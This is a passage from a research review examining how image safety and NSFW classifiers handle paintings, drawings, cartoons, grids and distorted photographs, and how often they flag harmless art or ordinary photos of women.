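| Deception | 0.762 | 0.384 | 0.827 | 0.422 |
| Self-harm | 0.421 | 0.521 | 0.557 | 0.613 |
| Shocking | 0.630 | 0.836 | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Politics | 0.271 | 0.597 | 0.605 | 0.909 |
| Health | 0.144 | 0.615 | 0.405 | 0.621 |

Q16 did worse on generated images than on real ones in five categories and better in four. If training on real images made a classifier worse at generated ones, Q16 should have done worse in all nine. GPT-4V, a much larger model with very different training, did worse in the same five categories and better in the same four. If the two models' changes were independent, they would match in all nine categories only about once in 500 times.

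A more likely explanation is that the two sources returned different pictures for the same search terms. LAION-5B contains images from web pages, while Lexica contains images that users generated with Stable Diffusion, so some categories may have had more blatant content in one source than in the other. F1 also depends on the proportion of images that are unsafe. A program that flagged everything would score 0.53 on all the LAION-5B images and 0.61 on all the Lexica images, and the difference could be larger within a single category.

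This also weakens the evidence from sexual content. The nudes on Lexica may have been harder to recognize than those in LAION-5B, whatever their style, but that alone would not explain why MultiHeaded did better on the Lexica nudes. Separating style from subject matter requires showing the classifiers the same scenes in two styles.

### Repainting the same photographs

To find what the missed images had in common, they first used CLIP embeddings to cluster the sexual images that SD_Filter, NSFW_Detector and NudeNet had wrongly passed, then examined the most central image of each cluster. Of the four clusters of generated images, two centered on nudity in an artistic style and two on grids, in which several small pictures make up one image. Few of the misses were real images of realistic nudity. Missed violent images from Lexica also included artistic fighting scenes and grids.

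Four central images can't show how common a style is among the misses, or whether it caused them. Qu and colleagues therefore ran their test with oil paintings and grids made from 40 LAION-5B photographs, 20 sexual and 20 violent. NudeNet and NSFW_Detector had correctly recognized the sexual photographs, and Q16 the violent ones. The researchers used Stable Diffusion to turn each photograph into an oil painting at six strengths, from a slight change to a strong one, and also made grid versions in three sizes. This gave nine variants of each photograph, or 360 in total.

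The researchers then checked by hand whether each variant still showed the same content, which left only 17 photographs and 153 variants. Each remaining photograph had exactly nine variants, so they apparently dropped a photograph entirely if any of its variants had changed too much. In general, the classifiers were correct less often as the painting style got stronger and the grids got larger.

This is better evidence than the comparison between LAION-5B and Lexica, because the subject matter stayed the same. However, 17 scenes is a small sample. If about half were violent, each classifier judged eight or nine scenes, and one changed verdict at a given strength would shift its score by about 12 percentage points.

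The selection of the photographs also matters because all three classifiers started with perfect scores. Their scores could only fall, and some of the original verdicts may have been borderline. In a separate test, faint random noise changed almost no verdicts, which suggests that not every alteration would have caused the decline. But the noise was a much weaker alteration than the digital painting.

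The test also contained only harmful scenes, so it can't show whether a classifier no longer recognizes nudity in a painting or just gives lower scores to paintings in general. In the second case, the classifier might still score painted nudes higher than painted landscapes, and its developers could fix it by lowering the threshold for paintings. To tell the two apart, the researchers would have had to repaint harmless photographs as well and compare the scores.

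The test also does not isolate the effect of paint. Stable Diffusion made all of the paintings, so they may contain traces of the generator that a painting on canvas would not. The grids lowered the scores without imitating any artistic medium, so perhaps these classifiers do worse on any image that looks unlike their training data, including oil paintings. A stronger study would use several hundred harmful and harmless scenes in styles including charcoal, watercolor and cartoon, and human artists would make some of the versions.

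### Labels for drawings

Developers had known for years that drawings might need separate treatment. In 2016 the web company Yahoo released Open NSFW, a free model for detecting pornography. The Register's *Yahoo! couldn't! detect! hackers! in! its! network! but! can! spot! NSFW! smut!* (2016) quotes two Yahoo engineers who knew of no other open-source model that did this. Yahoo's documentation says the model covers only pornographic images and excludes sketches and cartoons, but people who use it to screen fan art may not know about that exclusion.

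Other developers gave drawings their own labels. The documentation of one free model, *NSFW Detection Machine Learning Model*, defines five:

- "drawings" for harmless drawings, including anime
- "hentai" for pornographic drawings
- "neutral" for other harmless images
- "porn" for pornographic images and sexual acts
- "sexy" for sexually explicit images that are not pornography

With this scheme, a filter's result depends on which labels its operator blocks. Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, describe how other researchers had cleaned image datasets using a network with the same five labels. The filter used only the "porn" score. A pornographic drawing that the network correctly recognized as hentai could therefore pass, and the more confident the network was in that label, the lower the "porn" score would probably be. Leu and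 colleagues tested the filter only on harmless images, so they did not measure how often this happened.

Hive, whose classifier Bluesky uses, handles drawings differently from class to class. According to Hive's *Visual Moderation*, its main class for explicit content includes drawings, paintings and textbook diagrams. The classes for nudity and sexual activity apply the same definitions to drawings as to photographs, but the classes for bras and cleavage cover only photographs.

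Another class, "realistic NSFW", excludes classical paintings and sculptures but includes animated pornography and obscene graffiti. Despite its name, it separates art from other sexual images more than photographs from drawings. Customers can use it if their policy permits artistic nudity.

Under another Hive rule, a grid of pictures, the layout that caused trouble in *UnsafeBench*, gets the label of its most explicit picture. Hive's *Class Descriptions* also lists classes that identify only the medium, such as "drawing" or "animated", which customers can combine with the others to exempt illustrations. All these rules define the correct label, but they don't show how often the classifier assigns it to a drawing.

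### One concept of nudity or two?

Networks can learn separate labels for drawings very well. Akyon and Temizel (2023), in *State-of-the-Art in Nudity Classification*, trained several networks on LSPD, a dataset with labels similar to the five above. The best one, a CNN, had an F1 of 0.955 for hentai, 0.960 for harmless drawings and 0.962 for pornographic photographs. A safety checker from LAION that had not trained on LSPD scored higher on hentai (0.891) than on pornographic photographs (0.692). This gap may reflect the dataset's labels rather than drawn nudity being easier to recognize. The "sexy" category also includes explicit nudity, which blurs the line between "sexy" and "porn", while hentai has no similarly overlapping category.

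High scores on both photographs and drawings could come from a single concept of nudity or from two unrelated rules, one for skin and body parts in photographs and one for the drawing style of hentai. When Akyon and Temizel tested their LSPD-trained network on the NudeNet dataset, they counted both "porn" and "hentai" as "nude", and the network did slightly better than one trained on NudeNet (0.896 compared with 0.886). But they combined the two labels after the network had classified the images, so the result doesn't show whether the network had learned one concept or two separate rules.

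A more informative test would train a classifier on nudity in photographs only and then try it on drawings. *Pornographic Cartoon Video Detection through Deep Neural Networks* (Ishikawa, Perez and Avila, 2018) came close to this. The researchers collected 739 cartoon videos, 195 of them pornographic. They extracted features from the cartoons using a CNN trained to detect pornography in films of real people, where it was 97.9 percent accurate. A simpler program then classified each cartoon from these features.

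| Information used | Features learned from filmed pornography | Features after further training on cartoons |
|---|---|---|
| Still frames | 330 of 370 correct | 363 of 370 correct |
| Motion | 346 of 370 correct | 364 of 370 correct |
| Both | 347 of 370 correct | 365 of 370 correct |

The network did better than always answering "not pornographic", which would have been right for about 272 of the 370 videos, so what it had learned from real bodies was useful for drawn ones. Motion data transferred better than still frames, perhaps because it records how parts of the picture move, without their color or texture, and a sexual act may involve similar movements in a film and a cartoon. Further training on cartoons improved the still-frame results most, as one would expect if the original features depended partly on the look of photographs.

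These results support the idea that photographed and drawn pornography are partly represented by the same features in the network. The experiment shows that the network's features contained information about drawn pornography, but the original filter might still have missed the cartoons, because flagging them also depends on how its final step uses those features.

### Disturbing cartoons

Cartoons can be harmful without being pornographic. Around 2017, parents and journalists drew attention to YouTube videos in which popular children's characters hurt each other, drank urine or took part in sexual scenes. People called the phenomenon Elsagate, after Elsa from Disney's *Frozen*. In *Combating the Elsagate Phenomenon*, Ishikawa, Bollis and Avila (2019) present what they describe as the first public dataset of these videos, with 1,396 Elsagate cartoons and 1,898 harmless ones. Both groups contain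 only cartoons, so a classifier could not separate them just by recognizing that a video was drawn.

The researchers first compared two CNNs of the same design, one trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs and the other on filmed pornography. They trained a final classifier on the cartoons using each network's features from still frames and motion. Accuracy was 96.1 percent with the ImageNet features and 94.8 percent with the pornography features. Training on real sexual content gave no advantage, possibly because many of the cartoons showed other things, such as gore and toilet humor.

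They then collected new videos seven months after the first set. On these, the accuracy of one network, NASNet, fell only from 95.3 to 92.6 percent. Another, SqueezeNet, had scored slightly higher than NASNet on the first set, but it fell from 96.1 to 62.0 percent. The measure gives equal weight to both groups, so guessing would score 50 percent. SqueezeNet's high score on the first set must have depended largely on features that the new videos lacked.

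Even NASNet, at 92.6 percent, could have been distinguishing cheap animation from professional animation rather than recognizing disturbing events. Each video's label depended on its source. The Elsagate videos came from channels that Reddit users had reported, and the harmless ones came from official channels such as Cartoon Network and Disney.

The networks' shared errors support both readings. They wrongly flagged some harmless videos whose colors and movement resembled Elsagate, which suggests that they used surface statistics. But some of the Elsagate videos they missed showed the usual characters doing nothing grotesque, so the networks may have been more accurate than the labels. Most errors involved nursery and counting rhymes, which appeared in both the harmless and Elsagate groups and differed mainly in production quality. A sensitivity test could settle the matter by using pairs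 of clips from the same animators, one in which a character helps a friend up and one in which he pushes the friend down the stairs.

### What is known about newer systems

The classifiers in *UnsafeBench* are now mostly of historical interest, and far more capable models have replaced GPT-4V, but older filters are still in use. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) reports a test of an NSFW detector on the output of current image generators. For one generator, Bagel, filtering lowered the average unsafe score on one set of prompts only from 0.473 to 0.267. Some of the remaining unsafe content may have been violence or other material that such a detector doesn't look for.

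Newer systems probably handle drawings better, but nobody appears to have published separate results on photographs, paintings and drawings for ShieldGemma 2, LlavaGuard, Meta's Llama Guard 4 or the leading vision-language models of 2026. Developers usually break their results down by type of harm instead. *SafeVision* (2025) does so, although its users can choose whether nude art counts as adult content. *SingGuard* reports F1 scores well below 0.7 for Llama Guard 4 in most of its image tests, but these scores combine all styles.

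*Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026) compares how often leading commercial image editors accept safe and unsafe pictures. In the sexual category, OpenAI's editor accepted 60.4 percent of the safe pictures and 14.8 percent of the unsafe ones, so it responded to their content. In the hate category, it accepted 65.9 percent of the safe pictures and 68.1 percent of the unsafe ones. The effect of the medium on either result is unknown.

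Some studies come closer to comparing media. Li and colleagues found that LlavaGuard had an F1 of 0.530 on a set of generated images and 0.666 on the photographs in SMID. But SMID is also the main source of LlavaGuard's training images, so familiarity could explain the difference. *GuardianBench* (2026) tested whether 16 VLMs could tell a safe instruction from a dangerous one for the same scene. Most of its scenes are computer renderings, but it also includes 50 real photographs to check whether the renderings caused the models' errors. On the photographs, the models still judged both instructions correctly only 49.4 percent of the time on average. Bad rendering is therefore not the main cause of the errors, at least for this task, which concerns what a robot should do rather than what a picture shows.

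In *FVH-Bench*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested safety classifiers on 500 harmful diagrams, posters, fake documents and similar images from current generators. They give the example of a cheerful cartoon poster with dangerous advice about medication. Llama Guard 4 caught 14.6 percent of the images, ShieldGemma 2 caught 5.6 percent and LlavaGuard caught 1.6 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, instructed with a general safety policy, caught 62.6 percent. The harm lies in what the images help people do, and a photograph of the same poster would contain the same bad advice, so the low rates don't by themselves show that the classifiers can't understand illustrations. Some of the harms also fall outside the policies that the specialized classifiers trained on.

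Google's ShieldGemma 2 is the system whose training most directly addresses style. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) describes generating about 10,000 training images for each of three policies by combining a topic, a setting, a region and an image style. One example is a pointillist painting of a gunman firing into a crowded market. The developers also added 120,000 real images from the web. Training on varied styles should help if the harmless images come in the same styles as the harmful ones.

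On Google's own generated test images, ShieldGemma 2 had F1 scores of 88.6 percent for sexual content, 93.7 percent for dangerous content and 85.0 percent for violence. On images from *UnsafeBench*, which Google relabeled to match its own policy, its F1 for sexual content was 64.2 percent. The two sets differ in style, in subject and in how many images are unsafe, so the cause of the gap is unclear. The process that produced Google's test images specifies a style for each one, so Google could probably score each style separately without making or labeling new images.

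## What do blur, noise and color changes do to the verdict?

Blur, noise and loss of color are simpler changes than repainting a photograph, which alters many things at once. Researchers can apply each of them to any picture with a short formula, in steps of known size, without moving any object. They can therefore work out what the change removed and use a wrong verdict as a clue to what the classifier relied on.

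### What each distortion removes

A row of eight pixels might have brightness values 40, 60, 40, 60, 140, 160, 140 and 160. The alternating steps of 20 are texture, and the jump from 60 to 140 is the border between two surfaces.

Blur averages neighboring pixels. Averaging each pixel with the one to its right gives 50, 50, 50, 100, 150, 150 and 150, which removes the texture but only slightly softens the border. Noise adds a random amount to each pixel. Amounts between −30 and 30 hide the alternation of 20 but not the jump of 100. Grayscale keeps the brightness values and discards the color.

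| Distortion | Removes or hides | Mostly keeps | A failure would suggest reliance on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | Fine detail, including texture | Large shapes, color | Fine detail |
| Noise | Texture, faint edges | Large shapes with strong contrast | Texture |
| Grayscale | Color | Outlines, shading, texture | Color |

The last column follows a rule from *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026). If a distortion hurts a model more than it hurts people, the model probably depends more than people do on the features the distortion disrupts. If it hurts the model less, the model probably uses features that people don't.

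The skin-counting filter from 1996 finds no skin in a black-and-white photograph because every pixel has zero saturation. Milder color changes could also affect detection, since Riccio and colleagues list lighting among the things that disrupt skin detectors.

With a trained network, the inference is much less certain. Blur may have erased the harm, for example by turning a small knife into a smudge. *Know What You do not Know* (2025), a study of how VLMs express confidence, left out motion blur and zoom blur because they may change a picture's meaning. Distortions also remove more than one thing, as the table shows. A bigger problem is that a network may fail simply because the distortion is new to it, whatever features it normally uses.

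### ImageNet-C

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the standard test of distortions. It applies 15 distortions to ImageNet photographs, each at five strengths, including three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, weather such as snow and fog, and digital damage such as JPEG compression. Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged training on these distortions because they wanted to measure how well networks handle damage that wasn't in their training data.

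Some distortions are harder than others, so the benchmark divides each network's errors by those of AlexNet:

corruption error = 100 × network's errors at all five strengths / AlexNet's errors at all five strengths

On undistorted photographs, ResNet-50 got 23.9 percent wrong and AlexNet 43.5 percent, so ResNet-50's error rate was 55 percent of AlexNet's. That figure was 57 percent when only the brightness changed, but it rose to between 80 and 83 percent under the three kinds of noise and to 89 percent under a blur that imitates frosted glass. The average over all 15 distortions was 77 percent. Newer networks had become far more accurate, but Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no change in how well they kept their accuracy on distorted images.

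### People and networks on the same pictures

ImageNet-C compares networks with one another, whereas *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared three CNNs with people on 12 distortions. As in the cue-conflict experiment, people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose from 16 categories. They completed 82,880 trials in total.

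People and networks did about equally well on grayscale pictures. People did slightly better when contrast was low and much better when pictures were blurred or noisy. As the noise got stronger, people still spread their answers over all 16 categories, while one network, ResNet-152, labeled almost every picture "bottle".

Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, measured this tendency in the same data. For each pair of categories, they compared how often people or networks mistook the first for the second and the second for the first. The two rates differed in more pairs for people (71 percent) than for networks (54 percent), but the average difference was smaller for people, at 4 percentage points compared with 14. Training on distorted images made the networks' errors less lopsided overall, but the pattern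 still wasn't humanlike.

If strong noise pushes a safety classifier toward "safe", as it pushed ResNet-152 toward "bottle", the classifier will miss harmful pictures but label harmless ones correctly.

Geirhos and colleagues then trained new networks on distorted images. A network trained on one distortion beat people on that distortion, usually by a wide margin, but the training barely helped with other distortions and sometimes made results worse. For example, uniform noise shifts every pixel by a random amount, while salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white. The two look rather alike to people, but a network trained on either one did little better than guessing on the other. Even networks trained on eight distortions got only 11 to 14 percent right on whichever noise the researchers had left out, compared with about 6 percent for guessing and more than 70 percent for a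 network trained on that noise.

So failing under noise is poor evidence that a network relies on texture. The network trained on salt-and-pepper noise could recognize objects whose texture was badly damaged, yet it still failed on uniform noise. It had apparently adapted only to the kind of noise it was trained on.

### How far the gap has closed

Three years later, most of the accuracy gap had gone. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested 52 models and 90 people on 17 sets of altered images, including the 12 distortions from 2018. The best models were more accurate than people on 12 of the 17 sets. The largest gains came from more training data, up to 940 million images, rather than from new designs. (People again had only a fifth of a second per picture and might have done better with more time.)

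People still did better than the models on sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred photographs, all of which remove fine surface detail or make it misleading. The best models beat people on another distortion, which does the reverse of blur by keeping fine detail and removing coarse form. These results suggest that the models still made better use of fine detail than people do, and worse use of coarse form.

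Geirhos and colleagues also used Cohen's kappa to measure whether models and people failed on the same pictures. More accurate models made more humanlike errors on five of the 17 sets, but not on the 12 where the best models beat people.

Some of the progress may only reflect familiarity with the distortions. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, point out that blur, noise and compression are common on the web, so models trained on web images have already seen most of the distortions in ImageNet-C. They designed six artificial distortions that almost never occur online, such as a checkerboard of lighter and darker squares, and tested 58 models and 19 people on them. People did better at the strongest level of one distortion, but on most of the six the best model matched or beat the best person, which is hard to explain by familiarity.

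But the models processed the pictures differently from people. The agreement between their errors and people's ranged from 0 to 0.4, and Li and colleagues suspect that the models used whatever clues were left, including the background. A safety classifier that had learned to associate violence with dark alleys could also keep a correct verdict through heavy distortion without recognizing the attack.

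Xu and colleagues reanalyzed the 2021 experiments, grouping the distortions by how much they lowered human accuracy and leaving out those so strong that people were guessing. CLIP and similar models made the most humanlike errors under both mild and strong distortions. CNNs' errors were nearly as humanlike under mild distortions, but under strong blur and noise their agreement with people fell almost to zero. No model agreed with people as closely as people agreed with one another.

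VLMs that answer questions in text are also fairly robust to many common distortions, according to *Response Wide Shut?* (2025), presumably because their training data contains such distortions. In one experiment in *Beyond Feature Fidelity* (2026), stronger blur and noise had little effect on a model's accuracy on questions about images. From the mildest to the strongest level, accuracy fell from 59.3 to 55.3 percent for blur and from 59.3 to 58.3 percent for noise.

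### Safety classifiers under faint noise

Little evidence of this kind exists for safety classifiers. Qu and colleagues added very faint random noise to images from *UnsafeBench*. For each classifier, they drew 500 images that it had classified correctly, repeated the draw three times, and counted how many verdicts stayed correct.

| Type of classifier | Real images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
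| Four classifiers using CLIP embeddings | 99.9–100% | 99.9% |
| NudeNet, trained from scratch | 100% | 100% |
| InstructBLIP, a VLM | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| LLaVA, a VLM | 94.5% | 95.9% |

The small, older classifiers changed almost none of their verdicts. LLaVA changed about one in twenty, which is surprising for a much larger model but may be due to how its answers are scored. LLaVA answers in free text, and a second program sorts the answer into safe, unsafe or uncertain. Refusals count as unsafe, and the researchers assign uncertain answers at random, so a slight change in wording could flip a verdict. Running LLaVA twice on the unaltered images would show how much its verdicts vary without noise. A version of LLaVA that Qu and colleagues had fine-tuned on safety images kept 98.6 percent of its correct verdicts on *UnsafeBench* images and 96.6 percent on another set of generated images.

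This result rules out only the most fragile kind of classifier. The noise was far weaker than in the experiments with people, and the test included neither blur nor grayscale. A nudity detector that depended entirely on skin color would have passed, because faint noise barely changes skin color. Grayscale would be a more interesting test, because classifiers for nudity and gore may depend on color more than the object classifiers that did well on grayscale pictures.

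### Coarse form and local detail

Some images look harmless in their local details but show something hateful when seen as a whole. *Hate in Plain Sight* (2025) reports that moderation models respond to the details and miss the hateful message. This fits the 2021 results, in which people still outperformed models on pictures that depend on coarse form.

Detection has improved since. *Now You See the Hate* (2026) presents a defense with a balanced accuracy of 93.2 percent, which is the average of its accuracy on hateful and on harmless images. That system is specialized, and general-purpose models still have trouble combining local cues into a whole. In *GestaltBench* (2026), which tests this with harmless pictures, three VLMs, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, identified between 18 and 30 percent of the hidden subjects in a set of 60, while the two people who saw the same set averaged 67 percent.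 On one family of tasks in the benchmark, though, the best VLM beat the human average.

### A missed object or a lowered score

*Old Tricks, New Models* (2026) reports that three commercial moderation services reversed some of their verdicts on altered images that people could still recognize. The services' scores may have shifted only enough to cross a threshold, as may also have happened with the repainted photographs, so the reversals don't prove that the services no longer recognized the content.

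Suppose two classifiers flag any image that scores above 0.5. Both look at a stabbing and a picnic, first sharp and then blurred.

| | Stabbing, sharp | Stabbing, blurred | Picnic, sharp | Picnic, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Classifier B | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Blurring reverses both classifiers' verdicts on the stabbing. Classifier A still scores the stabbing far above the picnic, and a threshold of 0.4 for blurred images would correct its verdict. Classifier B gives both blurred pictures the same score, so no threshold can separate them.

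Cases like A's are probably common. *MONET* (2026), which describes how its developers filtered a large image collection, shows that pictures change gradually from safe to unsafe along a detector's scale. Any threshold will therefore have some pictures right next to it, and a tiny alteration can move them across it. Hendrycks and Dietterich found something similar in a companion test, ImageNet-P, which counts how often a network changes its answer along a series of nearly identical frames, such as a photograph sliding sideways one pixel at a time. The networks changed their answers surprisingly often, although a person would see the same object in every frame.

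Distortion may also push more pictures toward the threshold. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Bao and colleagues found that CLIP's embeddings of different images move closer together as distortion gets stronger. A classifier that uses these embeddings would then give harmful and harmless pictures increasingly similar scores. It might still rank them correctly under mild distortion, as A does, but fail like B as the distortion gets stronger.

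Researchers need the scores to tell the two apart, but some detectors return only a yes or no. OpenAI's moderation service returns both a verdict and its scores. Even with scores, a drop of 0.1 can mean a lot for one classifier and little for another, because each uses its scale differently. A safer measure is how often a classifier scores a distorted harmful picture above an equally distorted harmless one. In the example, only A does this, although a count of reversed verdicts would give A and B the same result.

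## Do safety classifiers flag harmless art and look-alikes?

Classifiers that miss harm in paintings can also flag harmless ones. But whether a flagged nude is a mistake depends on who labeled it. Qu and colleagues ignored the medium when they labeled *UnsafeBench*, while Riccio and colleagues count all artistic nudity as safe. A developer who taught a classifier to pass every painting would therefore lower its score on *UnsafeBench* and raise it on Riccio and colleagues' test.

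### Should a painting get the same verdict as a photograph?

Riccio and colleagues base their rule on typical cases, describing typical pornography as formulaic and aimed at arousal, and typical art as original and inviting contemplation. They concede that any such criteria oversimplify. Some philosophers argue that nothing can be both art and pornography, others think the two overlap, and some artists deliberately work in the overlap. The dictionary definition the researchers quote depends on whether the maker intended to stimulate erotic or aesthetic feelings. Two people can therefore see the same naked body in a picture and disagree about whether it is art or pornography, without either misreading the picture.

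It may be easier to ask what harm a rule should prevent, and whether that harm survives when someone redraws the photograph.

Some harms depend on whether an image shows a real person. Meta's *Adult Nudity and Sexual Activity* policy removes sexual images by default in case they show someone who is underage or did not consent. A moderator usually can't tell from a photograph whether the woman in it agreed to its publication. The same question arises for a painting of a recognizable former partner or a realistic AI-generated nude of a real person, but not for a painting of an imaginary woman. Meta's *Adult Sexual Exploitation* policy bans images of non-consensual sexual touching, except in art that depicts people who aren't real.

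Other images can be harmful without showing a real person or event. A drawn swastika is as hateful as a photographed one, and a racist caricature is itself a drawing. Meta's *Child Sexual Exploitation, Abuse and Nudity* bans child nudity in both real and non-real depictions. Violence is less clear-cut. The Bluesky guidelines that Majumdar and colleagues gave to their models restrict graphic violence but exempt violence in "clearly fictional or artistic contexts", so a painting of a stabbing may be acceptable when a photograph of one is not.

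An invariance test should account for these differences. Under almost any policy, a classifier should give a hate symbol the same verdict after it is redrawn. But redrawing a nude is a fair test only if the policy ignores the medium.

In *VModA*, Bao, Wang and colleagues (2025) found inconsistent or debatable labels in each of five popular collections of unsafe images. They relabeled the images by hand and sent corrections to the maintainers. The maintainers of two collections had confirmed the changes by the time the paper was published.

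### What the platforms allow

Meta's policy depends heavily on how an image was made. The table shows its basic rule for images of naked adults with visible genitals or female nipples, without the exceptions for medical images, protest and breastfeeding.

| Picture | Meta's rule |
|---|---|
| Photograph | Removed |
| AI-generated image, realistic or not | Removed |
| Digital drawing | Removed |
| Photograph of a painting or sculpture | Allowed, but for adults only and with a warning label if nudity is the focus |

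Meta's policy lets an artist post a photograph of a nude drawn in charcoal, but not the file of the same nude drawn on a tablet. To apply this rule, a classifier has to tell real charcoal from a digital imitation by its surface, because both show the same body. A classifier that recognized only what a picture depicts could not do this. The oil paintings that Qu and colleagues made with Stable Diffusion would count as AI-generated images under the policy, so it would forbid the nudes among them, just as it forbids the original photographs.

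Hyperallergic's *Leaked Document Lays Out Facebook’s Policy on Sex and Nudity in Art* describes an earlier internal Facebook document that also separated "handmade art" from "digitally created" art and allowed nudity and sexual activity only in handmade art. Meta's separate page for advertisers, also called *Adult Nudity and Sexual Activity*, bans nudity even where ordinary posts may show it, with some exceptions for art and health.

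*Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) lists a "nudity" label, for which Bluesky gives artistic nudes as an example, and a "sexual-figurative" label for art with sexual themes. Bluesky shows posts with either label by default but hides posts labeled "porn". Majumdar and colleagues' benchmark counts a post with any of these labels as "unsafe", so a classifier can be correct by the benchmark's standard when it flags an artistic nude that Bluesky shows by default.

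Google's *Nudity & Sexual Content Policy* for YouTube may permit sexual content if its main purpose is educational, documentary, scientific or artistic and it isn't gratuitous. A documentary about breast cancer can show bare breasts, but a user who posts clips from it for sexual gratification breaks the rules. YouTube says reviewers decide on such exceptions case by case. No classifier could apply this rule from the pixels alone, because the clips contain the same frames as the documentary.

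A platform's staff and software don't always follow its rules. *Censored, from the Archives*, a timeline by the campaign group Don't Delete Art, describes how Facebook blocked an image and later apologized, explaining that it makes "an exception for statues".

### Three classifiers and 143 removed artworks

The platforms keep their own classifiers secret, so Riccio and colleagues tested three public ones: NudeNet, OpenNSFW2 (a version of Yahoo's Open NSFW) and Private Detector, from the dating app Bumble. They used three collections of images:

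- 143 works by almost 80 contemporary artists that online platforms, most often Instagram, had removed between 2016 and 2023. Don't Delete Art supplied them.
- 3,173 nudes from WikiArt, an online art collection. About four times as many show women as men.
- 3,043 pornographic images from Reddit, all recent, so that the classifiers were unlikely to have trained on them.

The table shows the share of each collection that the classifiers flagged. The researchers count every flag in the first two columns as a false alarm. The last row shows a CLIP-based method that they tried later.

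| Classifier | Removed artworks | WikiArt nudes | Pornography |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 34.7% | 8.0% | 95.8% |
| OpenNSFW2 | 47.9% | 35.8% | 94.7% |
| Private Detector | 21.5% | 7.4% | 72.2% |
| CLIP with category names | 15.3% | 2.1% | 82.8% |

Of the three original classifiers, Private Detector flagged the least art, but it was more permissive about nudity in general and also missed 28 percent of the pornography. NudeNet flagged nearly as few WikiArt nudes and caught almost all of the pornography, so it was much better at distinguishing them. NudeNet flagged more of the removed artworks than Private Detector did, but the difference between its pornography and art rates was still larger, at 61 percentage points compared with 51. This comparison is rough because the study reports each classifier's verdicts at only one threshold, and a stricter setting might have improved Private Detector's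 result.

The rates for the removed artworks are a poor estimate of the rates for art in general. The collection contains only works that a platform had already taken down, so it probably has an unusually large share of pictures that look like pornography. About two thirds of the works are photographs or photorealistic drawings. Meta's current rule forbids most nude photographs, even artistic ones, so many of these flags would be correct under that rule.

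WikiArt is a better guide to how classifiers treat paintings, and its results varied with the paintings' age and style. OpenNSFW2 flagged 51 percent of the female nudes from before 1800, but 21 percent of those from 2000 or later. Perhaps older painters more often rendered skin realistically, which would make their nudes look more like photographs. The differences between artists fit this explanation. All three classifiers flagged the same 11 of 53 works by Zinaida Serebriakova, who painted fairly naturalistic nudes, but only 3 of 54 by Amedeo Modigliani, whose figures are flat and elongated. However, the two may also have preferred different poses, and nobody compared the same pose in both styles.

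Explicitness doesn't seem to explain which art the classifiers flagged. They agreed on only 60 of the 143 removed artworks: all of them flagged 5 and passed 55. The 5 were no more explicit than the 55, but the body tended to be near the center with fewer objects around it. On WikiArt, NudeNet and Private Detector flagged female nudes more often than male ones (8.3 percent compared with 5.5 percent for NudeNet), while OpenNSFW2 flagged both at about the same rate.

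### Teaching a classifier about art

Riccio and colleagues then trained the three classifiers further, using most of the WikiArt nudes as safe examples and most of the pornography as unsafe ones. All three then correctly classified more than 95 percent of the held-out WikiArt and Reddit images. The training hardly helped on the removed artworks. The share passed as safe rose from 52 to 58 percent for OpenNSFW2, but fell from 65 to 64 percent for NudeNet and from 79 to 58 percent for Private Detector.

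The researchers conclude that visual information may not be enough to tell this art from pornography, but their training data may be a simpler explanation for the results. The safe examples were mostly paintings and other traditional art, and the unsafe ones were photographs from Reddit, so a network could do well by learning that brushstrokes are safe and photographs are not. That rule fails on a collection made up largely of photographs. The experiment would be more informative if the training data included artistic photographs and drawn pornography.

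Their other remedy used CLIP. They chose five phrases for pornography, such as "Obscene Nudity", and five for art, such as "Fine Art Nudity". CLIP turned the phrases and each image into embeddings, and the image's label was decided by a weighted vote in which phrases closer to the image counted for more. This method flagged less art than any of the three classifiers (last row of the table).

Riccio and colleagues attribute this gain to combining text with images, but the only text was category names. CLIP received no title, artist or caption, so all its information about a particular artwork came from the pixels. Its success is therefore evidence that the pictures contain enough information to classify them.

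CLIP was also more permissive than NudeNet and missed 17 percent of the pornography. None of the missed images showed intercourse, and most showed women in refined poses and lighting. CLIP may have treated refined lighting as a sign of art, which would mean it still relied partly on surface features.

### False alarms on ordinary photographs

Classifiers also flag pictures that are neither art nor pornography. Leu and colleagues measured how often this happens, and which people it affects, with three filters: the five-label network that other researchers had used to clean datasets, LAION's detector, and Stable Diffusion's built-in filter. They ran the filters on two sets of images showing people, 11,106 web images from Google Conceptual Captions (GCC) and 11,628 everyday photographs from MSCOCO, and on 11,685 images without people for comparison.

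LAION's detector flagged 834 images from GCC and 249 from MSCOCO, but only one image without people. The table breaks down the GCC results by how annotators perceived the people in each image.

| Group | Five-label network | LAION's detector | Stable Diffusion's filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1.2% | 18.5% | 5.5% |
| Men | 0.2% | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| Lighter skin | 0.7% | 8.4% | 5.2% |
| Darker skin | 0.1% | 1.9% | 1.6% |
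| Under 15 | 1.1% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| 15 to 29 | 0.9% | 12.3% | 6.8% |
| 30 to 64 | 0.4% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| 65 and over | 0% | 0% | 5.8% |

The difference between women and men is by far the largest. Most of the flagged women were doing ordinary things such as eating, playing sports or posing for a camera. The filters flagged few men, and many of those men had features that people associate with femininity.

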